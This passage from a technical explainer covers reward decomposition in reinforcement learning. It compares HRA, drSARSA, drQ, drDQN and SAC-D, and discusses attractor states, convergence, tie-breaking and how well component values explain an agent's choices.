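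Such values can still guide an agent well. A random player tends to reach nearby places sooner than distant ones, so moving toward a pellet usually raises its value. The approach works less well near danger. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent would refuse to cross a bridge because a random player would probably fall off.

The same problem appeared in Ms. Pac-Man. An early version's score rose to about 10,000 points and then fell, because the ghost values outweighed everything else once only a few pellets remained. The researchers solved this by rescaling the combined value of everything that earned points to between 0 and 1, and reducing the ghost weight from −1,000 to −10. They also added random numbers to the action values for the first 50 steps and gave a bonus to actions the agent had rarely tried.

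These changes improved the score, but they would make a chart of the values even harder to interpret. The bars would no longer be in game points, and the rewards alone would no longer determine the agent's choice. Each ghost's bar would be calculated as if the ghost stood still, and a cherry worth 100 points would have the same weight as a banana worth 5,000.

### Why the separate values add up to too much

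The version with the maximum has a different flaw. The best value that a head can find in the next state is at least as high as its value for any particular action. Adding this up over all the heads gives

$$\sum_k \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a') \;\geq\; \max_{a'} \sum_k Q_k(s',a')$$

The two sides are equal only if some action is best for every component at once. HRA uses the left-hand side, but the agent can take only one action, so it can only be sure of getting the value on the right-hand side.

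An overestimate doesn't always change the decision. In the earlier example of a fork with a coin on each branch, HRA would overestimate the value just before the fork, but at the fork it would still correctly value each branch at 10. The overestimate becomes a problem when the agent can put off the choice.

Laroche and colleagues describe a simple case with two goals. Suppose the goals are worth 1 and 0.8, and reaching either one ends the episode. The agent can move to one of the goals in a single step or stay where it is. The discount factor is 0.9.

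| Action | Goal 1 head | Goal 2 head | HRA's total | True optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.62 | 0.90 |
| Move to goal 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Move to goal 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

For staying, the head for goal 1 computes its value as if the agent will move to goal 1 on the next step, which gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The head for goal 2 does the same for goal 2, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Staying therefore has a total of 1.62 and looks like the best action. Nothing has changed on the next step, so the agent stays again. It stays forever and earns nothing, while each head keeps predicting that the agent is about to move to that head's goal.

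More training doesn't help, because these are the values that HRA is supposed to learn. Laroche and colleagues compare the agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical puzzle that dies because it can't choose between food and water. The analogy is inexact, because the donkey could break its tie by choosing at random, while the agent prefers to stay even though one goal is clearly better than the other.

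The explanation is also misleading. Compared with moving to goal 1, staying appears to give up 0.1 on goal 1 and gain 0.72 on goal 2, so a developer would think the agent had found a way to collect most of both rewards. The numbers accurately show how HRA chose the action, but they incorrectly predict what will happen next. Updating every head using the same next action, the one with the largest summed value, would remove this flaw and reduce the value of staying to 0.9.

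### When an agent gets stuck

Laroche and colleagues call a state like this an *attractor*. They define it as a state $x$ in which

$$\max_{a} \sum_j w_j Q_j(x,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_j w_j \max_{a} Q_j(x,a)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of component $j$. The left-hand side is the total value of the best action, leaving out the option of staying put. The right-hand side is the value that HRA would give to staying put for one step. In the example with two goals, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 0.9 × (1 + 0.8) = 1.62. With these rewards, the starting state is an attractor whenever the discount factor is above about 0.56.

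An agent can get stuck even if it has no action for staying still. It may wander among similar states forever without choosing a goal.

Attractors also occur when the agent could collect every reward. Suppose there is a wall to the south of the agent and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Any step toward one fruit is a step away from the other two. Walking into the wall leaves the agent where it is, and HRA gives this action a value of $3\gamma^2$. Moving toward a fruit has a value of $\gamma + 2\gamma^3$. Walking into the wall has the higher value whenever $\gamma$ is between 0.5 and 1. At 0.9, for example, the values are 2.43 and about 2.36, so the agent keeps walking into the wall. At 0.4, they are 0.48 and about 0.53, so it collects a fruit.

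Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors can't occur if, for every component, no action is worse than wasting a turn. This condition can be true when an agent schedules work on several tasks, because working on one task only delays the others. It isn't true when an agent moves around a map, since a step toward one goal can lead away from another, or when reaching one goal ends the episode before the agent can reach the rest.

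They also prove a result that covers some navigation tasks. If moves have predictable effects, the agent can undo any move with another, and there are no penalties, then a state can't be an attractor as long as

$$\gamma \leq \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1}$$

For an agent that can move in four directions, the limit is 1/3. With such a low discount factor, ten steps of delay shrink a reward of 1 to less than 0.00002, so the agent ignores almost everything that isn't close by. Avoiding attractors ensures only that the agent keeps making progress toward some goal, not that its policy is optimal.

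### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues tested these predictions in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man. The maze has 76 positions, and at the start of each game every position except Pac-Boy's own has a 50% chance of holding a fruit. Pac-Boy earns 1 point for eating a fruit and loses 10 points for touching either of two randomly moving ghosts. The researchers trained a separate learner for each fruit location and each ghost, storing the values in tables. Because they used no neural network that could have generalised badly, any failures came from how the learners planned ahead.

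| How each learner plans ahead | Discount factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its own best next action | 0.9 | Moves to the centre and stops |
| Its own best next action | 0.4 | Near-optimal |
| A random next action | 0.9 | Rarely eats all the fruit |
| The agent's own next action | 0.9 | Near-optimal |

In the first row, Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It dodged the ghost perfectly but scored barely better than a simple linear version of Q-learning. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 solved the problem. That value is slightly above the limit of 1/3, but Laroche and colleagues explain that an agent that moves in four directions can get trapped only when the discount factor is above 1/2, because one of the four actions has to keep it in place. The agent that planned for random actions had trouble with the last few fruits because it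 avoided ghosts that were still far away.

The agent in the second row learned a little faster than the one in the last row and finished its games about 20 turns sooner. HRA can therefore train an agent very well when looking only a few steps ahead is enough. But a low discount factor makes distant rewards so small that random variation can easily hide them. When the researchers added noise to the rewards, the agent in the last row did better than the short-sighted one, even when the noise in its rewards had 100 times the variance.

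### Where HRA is useful, and how to label its values

HRA is a reasonable choice when performance matters more than explanation and the components rarely compete, or when a short-sighted policy is good enough. Researchers still use separate value estimates to speed up learning. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025), for example, uses a value network with a separate branch for each reward component to teach robots skills. A designer who uses HRA should still watch the agent play, because high values are not evidence that it is making progress. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared HRA's values with correct ones in Cliffworld and also saw it fail in Lunar Lander.

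In the version with the maximum, each value is the most that the agent could expect from a component if it took the given action and then pursued that component alone. No policy can do better on that component, so once training has converged, the values are never too pessimistic. This optimism could be dangerous for penalties. In the racing game, the crash head's value would be correct only if the driver did nothing but avoid crashes from the next step on. If the agent cuts corners to make progress, it will crash more often than the bar indicates.

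A chart of these values should therefore carry a label such as "best possible if the agent pursued only this". Otherwise, most people would read the bars as a forecast of what the agent will collect. With the label, the bars in the two-goal example are correct, because the agent can still reach either goal after staying for one step.

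## Training components to predict the policy the agent follows

HRA's component values are wrong because each component assumes its own best next action. The components can predict what the agent will collect only if they all assume the same next action, one the agent would take. Decomposed SARSA (drSARSA) uses the action the agent takes next during training, including random moves. Decomposed Q-learning (drQ) uses the action with the largest sum of component values, which is the action the agent will take once it stops exploring.

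### Subagents and an arbitrator

This approach is older than HRA. In 2003, Russell and Zimdars proposed *Q-decomposition*, a design for coordinating simple agents, called *subagents*. Each subagent has its own learning process and, in every state, sends a Q-value for every action to a central *arbitrator*, which takes the action with the highest total Q-value.

Sending the arbitrator all the values works better than sending only a recommendation. Suppose one subagent values three roads at 10, 0 and 8, and another values them at 0, 10 and 8. If each recommended only its highest-valued road, the arbitrator would receive the first two roads and have no information that the third is nearly as good for both subagents. With all the values, it chooses the third road, which has the highest total, 16.

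The quality of the arbitrator's choice depends on the values it receives. Russell and Zimdars found that the agent reaches a globally optimal policy if every subagent runs SARSA, but not if they all run Q-learning. Simpkins and Isbell (2019) explain in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* that this is because no subagent controls what the agent does. A Q-learning subagent, like an HRA head, learns values as if the agent will go on to take that subagent's own best actions. A SARSA subagent learns from the action the arbitrator chose, so its values predict how much of its own reward the joint policy will bring.

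SARSA finds the optimal policy only if exploration fades out slowly during training. If 10% of the agent's moves are always random, SARSA finds the best policy for an agent that makes those random moves. That policy might keep the agent further from a cliff than it would need to be without them.

Adding the values also requires the subagents to measure reward on the same scale. Simpkins and Isbell tested this in a small world where a rabbit looks for food and avoids a wolf. The rabbit's final score fell when they multiplied the rewards for avoiding the wolf by 10, a mismatch that could easily arise if different programmers wrote the subagents. Reward decomposition doesn't normally have this problem, because all the components come from one reward function. But a designer who rescales a component before training, perhaps to make its bar easier to see, changes the agent's task.

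### The two updates side by side

In the pseudocode below, `explore(s')` returns a random action with probability ε and otherwise returns the action with the largest summed value in state `s'`. The learning rate α sets how far each estimate moves toward its target.

```
drSARSA                               drQ
------------------------------------  ------------------------------------
take a in s; observe s', all r[c]     take a in s; observe s', all r[c]
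b  <- explore(s')                     b  <- explore(s')

a' <- b                               a' <- argmax_x  sum_c Q[c](s', x)

for each component c:                 for each component c:
  y <- r[c] + γ Q[c](s', a')            y <- r[c] + γ Q[c](s', a')
  Q[c](s,a) <- (1-α) Q[c](s,a) + α y    Q[c](s,a) <- (1-α) Q[c](s,a) + α y

s <- s';  a <- b                      s <- s';  a <- b
```

Only the line that sets `a'` differs. (If `s'` ends the episode, all its values are zero.) HRA has the same structure but chooses a separate `a'` for each component inside the loop.

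Juozapaitis and colleagues print all three algorithms in a single listing, which has a small error. It chooses drQ's `a'` using the values of state $s$, whereas their text correctly uses the next state, $s'$. A programmer who copied the listing exactly could train every component on the wrong action.

The random draw in drSARSA adds noise to the targets. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an algorithm that combines Q-decomposition with Expected SARSA, which averages over all possible next actions, weighted by their probabilities. The algorithm calculates those probabilities from the summed values because they must match the whole agent's behavior.

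Adding up drQ's targets over all the components gives the target of ordinary Q-learning:

$$\sum_c \big[r_c + \gamma Q_c(s',a')\big] = r + \gamma \sum_c Q_c(s',a') = r + \gamma \max_x Q(s',x)$$

The last step works because $a'$ is the action with the largest sum. A drQ agent that stores its values in a table therefore has the same totals as an ordinary Q-learning agent at every step, provided both start with the same totals and make the same random choices. Splitting the reward in this way shows which rewards make up each total without changing how well the agent plays.

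The drQ update comes from research on teams of agents. *Sparse Cooperative Q-learning* (Kok and Vlassis, 2004) splits the Q-learning update for a team's total reward into one update per agent, each using the joint action with the highest total Q-value. Replacing the agents with reward components gives drQ. Choosing the action is easier in drQ because a single agent can compare all its actions, while the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of a team.

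Kok and Vlassis needed the values only for coordination. When several agents shared a stored value, their method divided it equally among them. This wouldn't work for an explanation, because an equal share doesn't indicate whose reward it was. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead store separate values for each component.

### The two goals again

The earlier two-goal example shows how much the choice of next action matters. The goals are worth 1 and 0.8, reaching either one ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table shows the values each algorithm learns for staying put.

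| Algorithm | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 0.900 | 0.720 | 1.620 |
| drSARSA, 10% exploration | 0.866 | 0.025 | 0.891 |
| drQ | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |

Moving to goal 1 has a value of 1 in all three cases. With drQ and drSARSA, this is now the best action, so the agent no longer gets stuck.

For drQ, the next action after staying is to move to goal 1, which gives 0.9 × 1 for goal 1 and nothing for goal 2. The drSARSA agent makes a random move 10% of the time, so it takes each of the two inferior actions with probability 1/30 and moves to goal 1 with probability 28/30. If $x$ and $y$ are the two component values for staying, then

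$$x = 0.9\Big(\tfrac{28}{30}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{30}\,x\Big), \qquad y = 0.9\Big(\tfrac{1}{30}\times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{30}\,y\Big)$$

The solutions are $x \approx 0.866$ and $y \approx 0.025$. The value for goal 2 is correct for the agent in training, which occasionally reaches it by accident. But people usually run the trained agent without exploration, and then it never goes to goal 2.

An error of 0.025 hardly matters, but the error grows with the size of the reward. If goal 2 were a pit with a reward of −10, drSARSA would learn a pit value of about −0.31 for staying, even though the greedy agent would never fall in. Participants in the study by Anderson and colleagues saw "paranoia" in component values of this kind.

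Juozapaitis and colleagues explain that reducing exploration isn't enough to solve this. An explanation compares the chosen action with actions the agent would normally reject, and the agent has to keep trying those actions to estimate their values accurately. A drQ agent can explore as much as it needs while learning the values of a policy that never explores. drSARSA is the better choice if the agent will keep making random moves when people use it, because it learns the values of a policy that includes those moves.

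### Why the components converge

Juozapaitis and colleagues state the main theorem about drQ for agents that store their values in a table. Let $Q_c^t(s,a)$ be the estimate for component $c$ after $t$ updates, and let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy. Then for every component, state and action, with probability 1,

$$Q_c^t(s,a) \to Q_c^{\pi^*}(s,a)$$

The conditions are the same as for ordinary Q-learning. The agent must update every combination of state and action infinitely often, and the learning rates must satisfy

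$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$$

The first condition on the learning rates keeps the steps large enough to correct any initial error. The second makes them shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. For example, a learning rate of $1/n$ for the $n$th update of each table entry satisfies both.

The usual proof that Q-learning converges depends on a *contraction*: if two sets of estimates differ by at most $d$, their expected targets differ by at most $\gamma d$, so repeated updates bring them together. This holds for drQ's totals but not for its components. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$, there is no immediate reward, and in the next state action $x$ has component values of 1 and 0 while action $y$ has 0 and 0.99. Action $x$ has the larger total, so the target for component 1 is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If $y$'s second value rises to 1.01, $y$ has the larger total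 and the target for component 1 drops to 0. A change of 0.02 in one estimate moves the target by 0.9, but a contraction would allow a move of at most 0.018.

Juozapaitis and colleagues sketch a way around this: the updates don't form a contraction early in learning, but they do after a finite number of steps. They leave the full proof to a longer version of their paper. When every state has a single best action, however, standard results are enough to complete the argument:

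1. The totals follow ordinary Q-learning, so they converge to their optimal values.
2. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap between the best and second-best totals in any state. Once every total is within less than $\Delta/2$ of its optimal value, the greedy action is optimal everywhere and never changes again.
3. From then on, the target for each component is $r_c + \gamma Q_c(s',\pi^*(s'))$. The next action no longer depends on the estimates, so the updates form a contraction, and the component values converge to those of $\pi^*$.

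In the example with two goals, the totals are 1, 0.9 and 0.8, so $\Delta$ is 0.1. The policy is settled once every total is accurate to within 0.05, but the component values may still be far off and need more training.

Lin, Lam and Fern published a full proof along these lines for their broader method, in which the agent learns how to combine its predictions instead of adding them up. Their algorithm calculates targets from a copy of its tables, which it refreshes every $K$ updates. If $K$ is large enough, the policy in the copy eventually becomes optimal and stays that way. The rest of the training only evaluates that policy, which brings the predictions to within any chosen margin of their correct values. They leave open whether the result holds for $K=1$. That question matters less for drQ, whose totals follow ordinary Q-learning without a copy of the tables.

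### Every component needs the full state

Laroche and colleagues proposed the same kind of update and called it *empathic planning* because each learner accounts for what the whole agent will do. They prove that the agent converges to the globally optimal policy if every learner observes the full state. To prove this, they add up the learners' equations, as above, and obtain the equation for the optimal total value, which has only one solution.

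Requiring the full state is a drawback because it rules out the smaller inputs that help HRA learn quickly. The agent's next action depends on all the fruits and ghosts, so a learner that receives information about only one of them can't predict what the agent will do. Laroche and colleagues therefore don't guarantee convergence for learners with partial input.

Such agents can still play well in practice. For example, the Pac-Boy agent that planned for its own next action played near-optimally. Each fruit's learner received only Pac-Boy's position and whether its fruit was still there, yet the agent needed only 10 epochs of training. The researchers never saw training fail to converge.

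An agent can play well even when its component values explain its choices poorly. Suppose a fruit is worth 0.9 when the agent is about to eat it, but only 0.35 when the agent will spend several steps collecting other fruits first. A learner whose input omits the other fruits can't tell these situations apart. If both are equally common, it learns a value of about 0.62 for each. The bar for this fruit would then be the same length whether the agent was heading straight for it or leaving it until later.

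### When two actions are equally good

The proof above assumes that every state has a single best action. Suppose instead that an action leads to a state with two possible next actions. One gives component rewards of 1 and 0, the other gives 0 and 1, and both end the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total value of the earlier action is always 0.9, but its component values depend on how the agent breaks the tie.

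| Choice in the next state | Component 1 | Component 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Always the second action | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A fair coin | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Each row is correct for one optimal policy. The theorem refers to "the optimal policy" as if there were only one, but here there are many, with different component values. The chart for the earlier action doesn't show this, because the tie occurs one step later.

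The component values may not settle on any of these rows. During training, the estimates for the two tied actions approach 1 at different rates, and whichever action currently has the higher estimate determines the targets for both components. In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learn a separate value for each of several objectives. When these agents break ties randomly, the values of an earlier action end up on the line between the values of the tied actions, at a point that depends on the learning rate and on which tied action was chosen recently.

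Vamplew and colleagues point out that this does not affect the agent's choice if it adds up its objectives with fixed weights, because every point on the line has the same total. The explanation would still change, because with a fair coin and a constant learning rate of 0.1, the value of component 1 would keep fluctuating around 0.45, typically by about 0.1 in either direction.

An obvious remedy is to always choose the first tied action in the list, both in training and in use. Vamplew and colleagues tested this on a small task with a nonlinear combination of objectives, where unstable values can lead to wrong choices. Compared with random tie-breaking, it reduced the share of trials that ended with the wrong policy by almost 30 percentage points, but many trials still failed. The researchers suggest that these failed because the greedy action kept changing while the estimates were settling.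 A tie-breaking rule doesn't prevent this, since two estimates are rarely exactly equal during learning.

Breaking the tie with a tiny difference in rewards worked much better. When the researchers reduced one of the rewards for one of the tied actions by 0.0001, almost all trials ended with the right policy. A designer who knows about a tie could do the same, and the component values would then at least describe one definite policy.

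### Training a neural network with drDQN

Most interesting tasks have too many states for a table, so Juozapaitis and colleagues combined drQ with the neural network algorithm DQN to make drDQN. The agent stores its experiences in a memory and trains on random batches of them. Each component has two sets of network parameters. Training updates the current parameters $\theta_c$ at every step, but copies them to the *target network*'s parameters $\theta'_c$ only periodically, so that the targets don't shift at every step.

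For a batch of $k$ experiences $(s_i, a_i, \vec r_i, s'_i)$, the algorithm first finds the action with the largest sum in each next state:

$$a_i^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s'_i,a';\theta'_c)$$

It then uses that action in the target for every component:

$$y_{c,i} = \begin{cases} r_{c,i} & \text{if } s'_i \text{ ends the episode} \\ r_{c,i} + \gamma\, Q_c(s'_i,a_i^+;\theta'_c) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

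Finally, it adjusts each component's parameters to reduce the squared error:

$$L(\theta_c) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(y_{c,i} - Q_c(s_i,a_i;\theta_c)\big)^2$$

drDSARSA, the neural network version of drSARSA, learns from old experiences stored in memory. The next action recorded in an experience may be one that the agent's current policy would no longer take, so drDSARSA draws a new next action from the current policy, including exploration. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that this worked at least as well as updating only on the agent's latest steps.

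The components can share the early layers of a network or have separate networks. Sharing layers saves computation, but a component with very large rewards may dominate what the shared layers learn. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) describes a robot with a separate network for each component. Each network gives a value to every pixel of the camera image, and the robot acts on the pixel with the highest total. All the networks use that joint choice in their targets, as in drDQN.

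The convergence theorem doesn't cover neural networks, and DQN has no general guarantee of converging. Errors in the components can also cancel out. If a network overestimates the reward for progress by 3 points and the penalty for crashing by 3 points, the total is still right and the agent plays well, but both bars in the explanation are wrong.

Near-ties are another problem. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the greedy action changes while DQN learns Atari games. A single training update changed it in about 10% of states. More than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, had estimated how many updates a change of that size would take, and their median estimate was 1,000. Over a training run, the greedy action changes about a million times in an average state. Late in training, when the agent's performance had stopped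 improving, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states.

Schaul and colleagues found that small gaps between the values of the best actions contribute to this. A training method that widens the gaps reduced the changes substantially, and replacing the deep network with a linear one reduced them even more. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that training on one batch also changes the network's outputs for states outside the batch, and that the resulting changes in values and policy reinforce each other.

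Switching between two actions with nearly equal values makes little difference to the targets in ordinary DQN, but it can change drDQN's component targets a lot, as when the target for component 1 dropped from 0.9 to 0. The target network keeps the greedy actions fixed for a while, but each new copy can change them in many states. Schaul and colleagues measured how often the greedy action changes in agents with a single reward, so their results don't show how much component values would move. To check an agent for this problem, a developer can draw the same chart from several versions of the network saved late in training. If the totals agree but the bars differ, the cause is probably a near-tie at a later step.

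### Cliffworld

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested all three algorithms in Cliffworld, a grid small enough for them to calculate the exact component values. The agent moves north, south, east or west, and a move into the edge of the grid leaves it where it is. The cliff, gold, monster and treasure components have these rewards:

| Cell | Reward | Ends the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | −10 | Yes |
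| Gold | +10 | No |
| Monster | −20 in the text, −2 in the caption | Yes |
| Upper treasure | +1 | Yes |
| Lower treasure | +15 | Yes |

The paper gives two penalties for the monster, one in the main text and one in the caption of the map. The best policy avoids the monster and goes around the cliffs to the lower treasure. But anyone reproducing the component values needs to know which penalty the researchers used, because the monster values would differ by a factor of ten.

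Each component had its own linear network, with the agent's position as input and four Q-values as output. The discount factor was 0.99. In results averaged over five runs, drDQN and drDSARSA learned the optimal policy, but HRA did not.

To measure how accurate the learned values were, the researchers calculated the exact component values of the greedy policy at each stage of training and averaged the absolute differences between the two. The average difference fell to nearly zero for drDQN and drDSARSA but stayed large for HRA. This is strong evidence that HRA's values don't describe its own policy.

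drDSARSA did surprisingly well on this test, given that its values should include accidents caused by exploration. With exploration at its final rate of 10% and four directions to choose from, an agent next to a cliff has a 2.5% chance of randomly stepping into it, which lowers its expected reward by 0.25 points. Averaging over all cells, actions and components may have made such errors look small. The Cliffworld results therefore show that both methods are much more accurate than HRA, but they are weak evidence of how the two methods differ.

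HRA's failure is easiest to see in cell (3,4), directly below a treasure. The agent should go up and collect it, but it goes right, hits the wall and stays in the cell until the episode ends. It does this because HRA's component values predict roughly the same treasure reward for every action, plus a gold reward for the three actions that don't end the episode.

The gold head's prediction for hitting the wall assumes that the agent will then get the gold, while the treasure head's assumes that it will then go up and get the treasure. The agent can't do both, because reaching the treasure ends the episode, so the cell is an attractor like the ones in Pac-Boy. Waiting one step reduces the predicted treasure reward by at most 0.15 points, or 1% of 15. A gold bar worth 10 points outweighs this loss unless it is more than 400 steps away.

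With drQ, both components predict rewards for an agent that goes up after hitting the wall. The gold value is then zero for both going right and going up, and the only difference is that going right delays the treasure by one step. drDQN learned values close to these correct ones.

The experiment tests the update rules well, but it is a weak test of neural networks. Each position had its own input, so the linear networks worked almost like tables, and learning about one cell had little effect on the others. Juozapaitis and colleagues also trained networks with a hidden layer of 64 units on Lunar Lander, where drDQN and drDSARSA learned to land safely and consistently. However, the researchers had no exact component values for Lunar Lander to compare with the learned ones.

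## Agents with a separate policy network, and agents already trained

The methods described so far choose an action by comparing the summed component values of every action. This only works when the list of actions is short. A steering wheel can turn to any angle, so an agent that drives a car can't compare every angle. Many agents for such tasks are *actor-critic* agents, which have two networks. The *actor* is the policy, which receives the state and outputs an action or a probability distribution over actions. The *critic* estimates values, and training uses its estimates to adjust the actor.

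A designer can split the critic's value into components, but these components don't directly determine the agent's action. A drQ agent swerves because swerving has the largest sum of component values, whereas in an actor-critic agent the actor alone produces the action, and the critic doesn't have to be running. The critic's values show why training pushed the actor toward swerving, but they explain the decision well only if the actor has learned to do what the critic rates highly. If the critic gives its highest total to steering 10 degrees left and the actor steers 4 degrees left, the component values support an action that the agent didn't take.

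Some critics estimate only the value of a state, $V(s)$, and not the value of each action in it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular actor-critic algorithm, usually has a critic of this kind. Splitting this value by reward type shows which rewards the agent can expect from that state onward, but not why it should prefer one action to another.

### SAC-D

Soft actor-critic (SAC) does have a critic that estimates Q-values. It also pays the agent an *entropy bonus* for keeping its actions varied, so that the actor doesn't settle on one behaviour too early. MacGlashan and colleagues adapted it to reward decomposition and called the result SAC-D. Their recipe, which also suits other actor-critic algorithms, has three steps:

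1. Give the critic one output per reward component.
2. Train each output with the algorithm's usual update, using that component's reward in place of the total.
3. Add up the outputs, and adjust the actor to increase the sum.

In step 2, the algorithm draws one next action from the actor and uses it for all the components. The components therefore describe one policy, as in drSARSA, and avoid HRA's double counting. They also share drSARSA's drawback, because the actor picks its actions partly at random during training. MacGlashan and colleagues, however, switched the randomness off when they tested their agents.

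The entropy bonus becomes an extra component with the reward

$$r_{\text{entropy}} = -\gamma\,\alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')$$

where $a'$ is the next action and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. An unlikely action earns more than a likely one. (The paper prints this reward without the minus sign. Anyone who copied it and left all the weights at 1 would penalise the agent for varying its future actions.) A chart has to include this component if its bars are to add up to the critic's total, even though it has nothing to do with the task.

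SAC trains two critic networks and uses the lower of their two estimates. This is a precaution, because an actor that looks for high values will also find values that are too high by mistake. With several components, there are two ways to take the minimum. Suppose the networks make these predictions for the same action:

| | Progress | Crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 10 | −6 | 4 |
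| Network 2 | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| Lower value for each component | 7 | −6 | 1 |
| All values from the network with the lower total | 10 | −6 | 4 |

Taking the minimum for each component, as the naive version of SAC-D does, gives a total of 1, which is lower than either network predicted. The improved version uses all the component values from the network with the lower total. The actor is trained only to maximize the total, so the precaution should apply to the total.

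The components can also interfere with each other during training because they share most of the critic's layers. A change that improves the crash prediction may worsen the progress prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues address this with conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which reweights the components' gradients at every step to favour whichever component would improve least. In practice, it gave less weight to components with very large errors, which stopped them from dominating the shared layers.

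The researchers compared the variants with ordinary SAC on eight simulated control tasks, including Lunar Lander and several walking robots. They trained each agent ten times per task, using other researchers' published settings for SAC. The naive version did significantly worse than SAC overall. SAC-D with both changes did slightly better than SAC on average, although its scores varied more. It clearly beat SAC on a walking task with obstacles, but the researchers make no strong claim about when to expect such a gain.

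SAC-D with the corrected minimum but without CAGrad matched SAC or came close on most tasks, but failed on Ant, a four-legged robot. Ant rarely falls in a way that ends the episode, even before training, so the critic had few examples of endings and predicted them badly. An ending cuts off every future reward and penalty, which produces a large error in each component. In ordinary SAC, some of those errors may cancel out in the total. When the researchers removed the endings from the task, most of the gap between SAC-D and SAC disappeared.

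However, CAGrad makes training much slower. On the obstacle task, SAC averaged 174 training steps per second, SAC-D 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad 26. The researchers point out that a faster optimiser might help. For a task like Lunar Lander, where SAC-D works without CAGrad, a designer can probably leave it out.

### Which components influence the action

With continuous actions, a developer can't draw a chart for every alternative. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a component's *influence*, meaning how much the agent's action would change without it. Ideally, they would retrain the agent without the component and compare the two policies. To avoid this, they keep the current component values, leave one out of the sum, and compare the directions in which the two sums would push the actor. If $\bar a$ is the action the actor chooses and $Q_{\neg i}$ is the sum without component $i$,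 then

$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{\bar a} Q(s,\bar a) - \nabla_{\bar a} Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a) \big\rVert$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\bar a}$ gives the direction in which a small change of action would raise the value fastest, and how fast. The constant $\lambda$ is a step size. Since the two sums differ only by component $i$ with its weight $w_i$, the formula simplifies to

$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,|w_i|\,\big\lVert \nabla_{\bar a} Q_i(s,\bar a) \big\rVert$$

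Influence therefore measures how steeply a component's value changes around the chosen action, regardless of the value's size. Dividing each influence by the total gives fractions that add up to 1.

The paper illustrates this with contour maps of three components over a two-dimensional action. Component 2 has a high influence, because without it the action would move toward the peak of component 1. Component 1 has a low influence, because component 2 outweighs it. Component 3 has a large value but hardly any influence, because its map is almost flat and the agent will receive nearly the same reward from it whatever action it takes.

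In a similar case with made-up numbers, a car can steer $x$ degrees to the left, and the total value is highest at $x = 1$.

| Component | Value as a function of $x$ | Value at 1° | Slope at 1° | Best angle without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | $20-(x-4)^2$ | 11 | +6 | 0° |
| Crashes | $-3x^2$ | −3 | −6 | 4° |
| Finishing | $100$ | 100 | 0 | 1° |

The bar for finishing would be by far the longest in a chart of values, yet finishing has no effect on the steering. A developer who saw only that bar might conclude that the car steers the way it does in order to finish.

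Influence is good for finding components that don't matter to a decision, but it's less reliable for ranking two that oppose each other. In the example, progress and crashes have the same influence, although leaving out crashes would move the best angle by 3 degrees and leaving out progress would move it by only 1. Their influences are equal because slopes cancel at a peak, so two opposing components must be equally steep there. In the paper's illustration, components 1 and 2 can have different influences because the chosen action is only close to the peak.

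MacGlashan and colleagues used component values and influence to diagnose faults in their agents. They acknowledge that the reward must have several parts, and they study only parts that add up to the total reward. They also note that influence requires a critic that estimates Q-values, and that the link between the critic's predictions and the actor's decisions is weaker in algorithms that adjust the actor using the rewards it collected.

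The most important limit of component values is that they can't be used to calculate how well an agent would do if it were retrained with different weights. Suppose a car's component values are 10 for progress and −3 for fuel, and a developer wants to double the weight on fuel. The developer can calculate without any training that the current policy would then be worth 10 − 6 = 4. But a retrained car might drive more slowly, with component values of 7.5 and −1 measured with the old weights. That policy is worth less than the current one under the old weights (6.5 against 7) but more under the new ones (5.5 against 4). From the original component values, the developer can conclude only that the best policy under the new weights is worth at least 4.

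### Explaining an agent that is already trained

Sometimes a developer has a finished agent and can't change how it learned. It is still possible to learn component values for its policy:

1. Freeze the policy, with its randomness on or off to match how people will use it.
2. Run it and record every state, action and next state, with a separate reward for each component. Start some runs with an action the policy wouldn't choose, then let the policy take over.
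3. For each recorded action, add up the discounted rewards of each component from that step on.
4. Train a network to predict these sums from the state and the action, with one output per component.
5. Check the predictions on runs that the network hasn't learned from.

Step 2 includes unusual first actions because the policy's own runs contain no examples of actions it always rejects. Exploration serves the same purpose in drQ. If runs are too short to show the full return, a developer can use the target $r_c + \gamma Q_c(s', \pi(s'))$ instead of the sum in step 3. This is easier than training drQ because the policy stays the same while the network learns its values. MacGlashan and colleagues similarly fitted a value for Lunar Lander's landing reward to 2,000 recorded flights. They warn that some flights ran out of time before the lander crashed or landed, which may have made their sums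 inaccurate.

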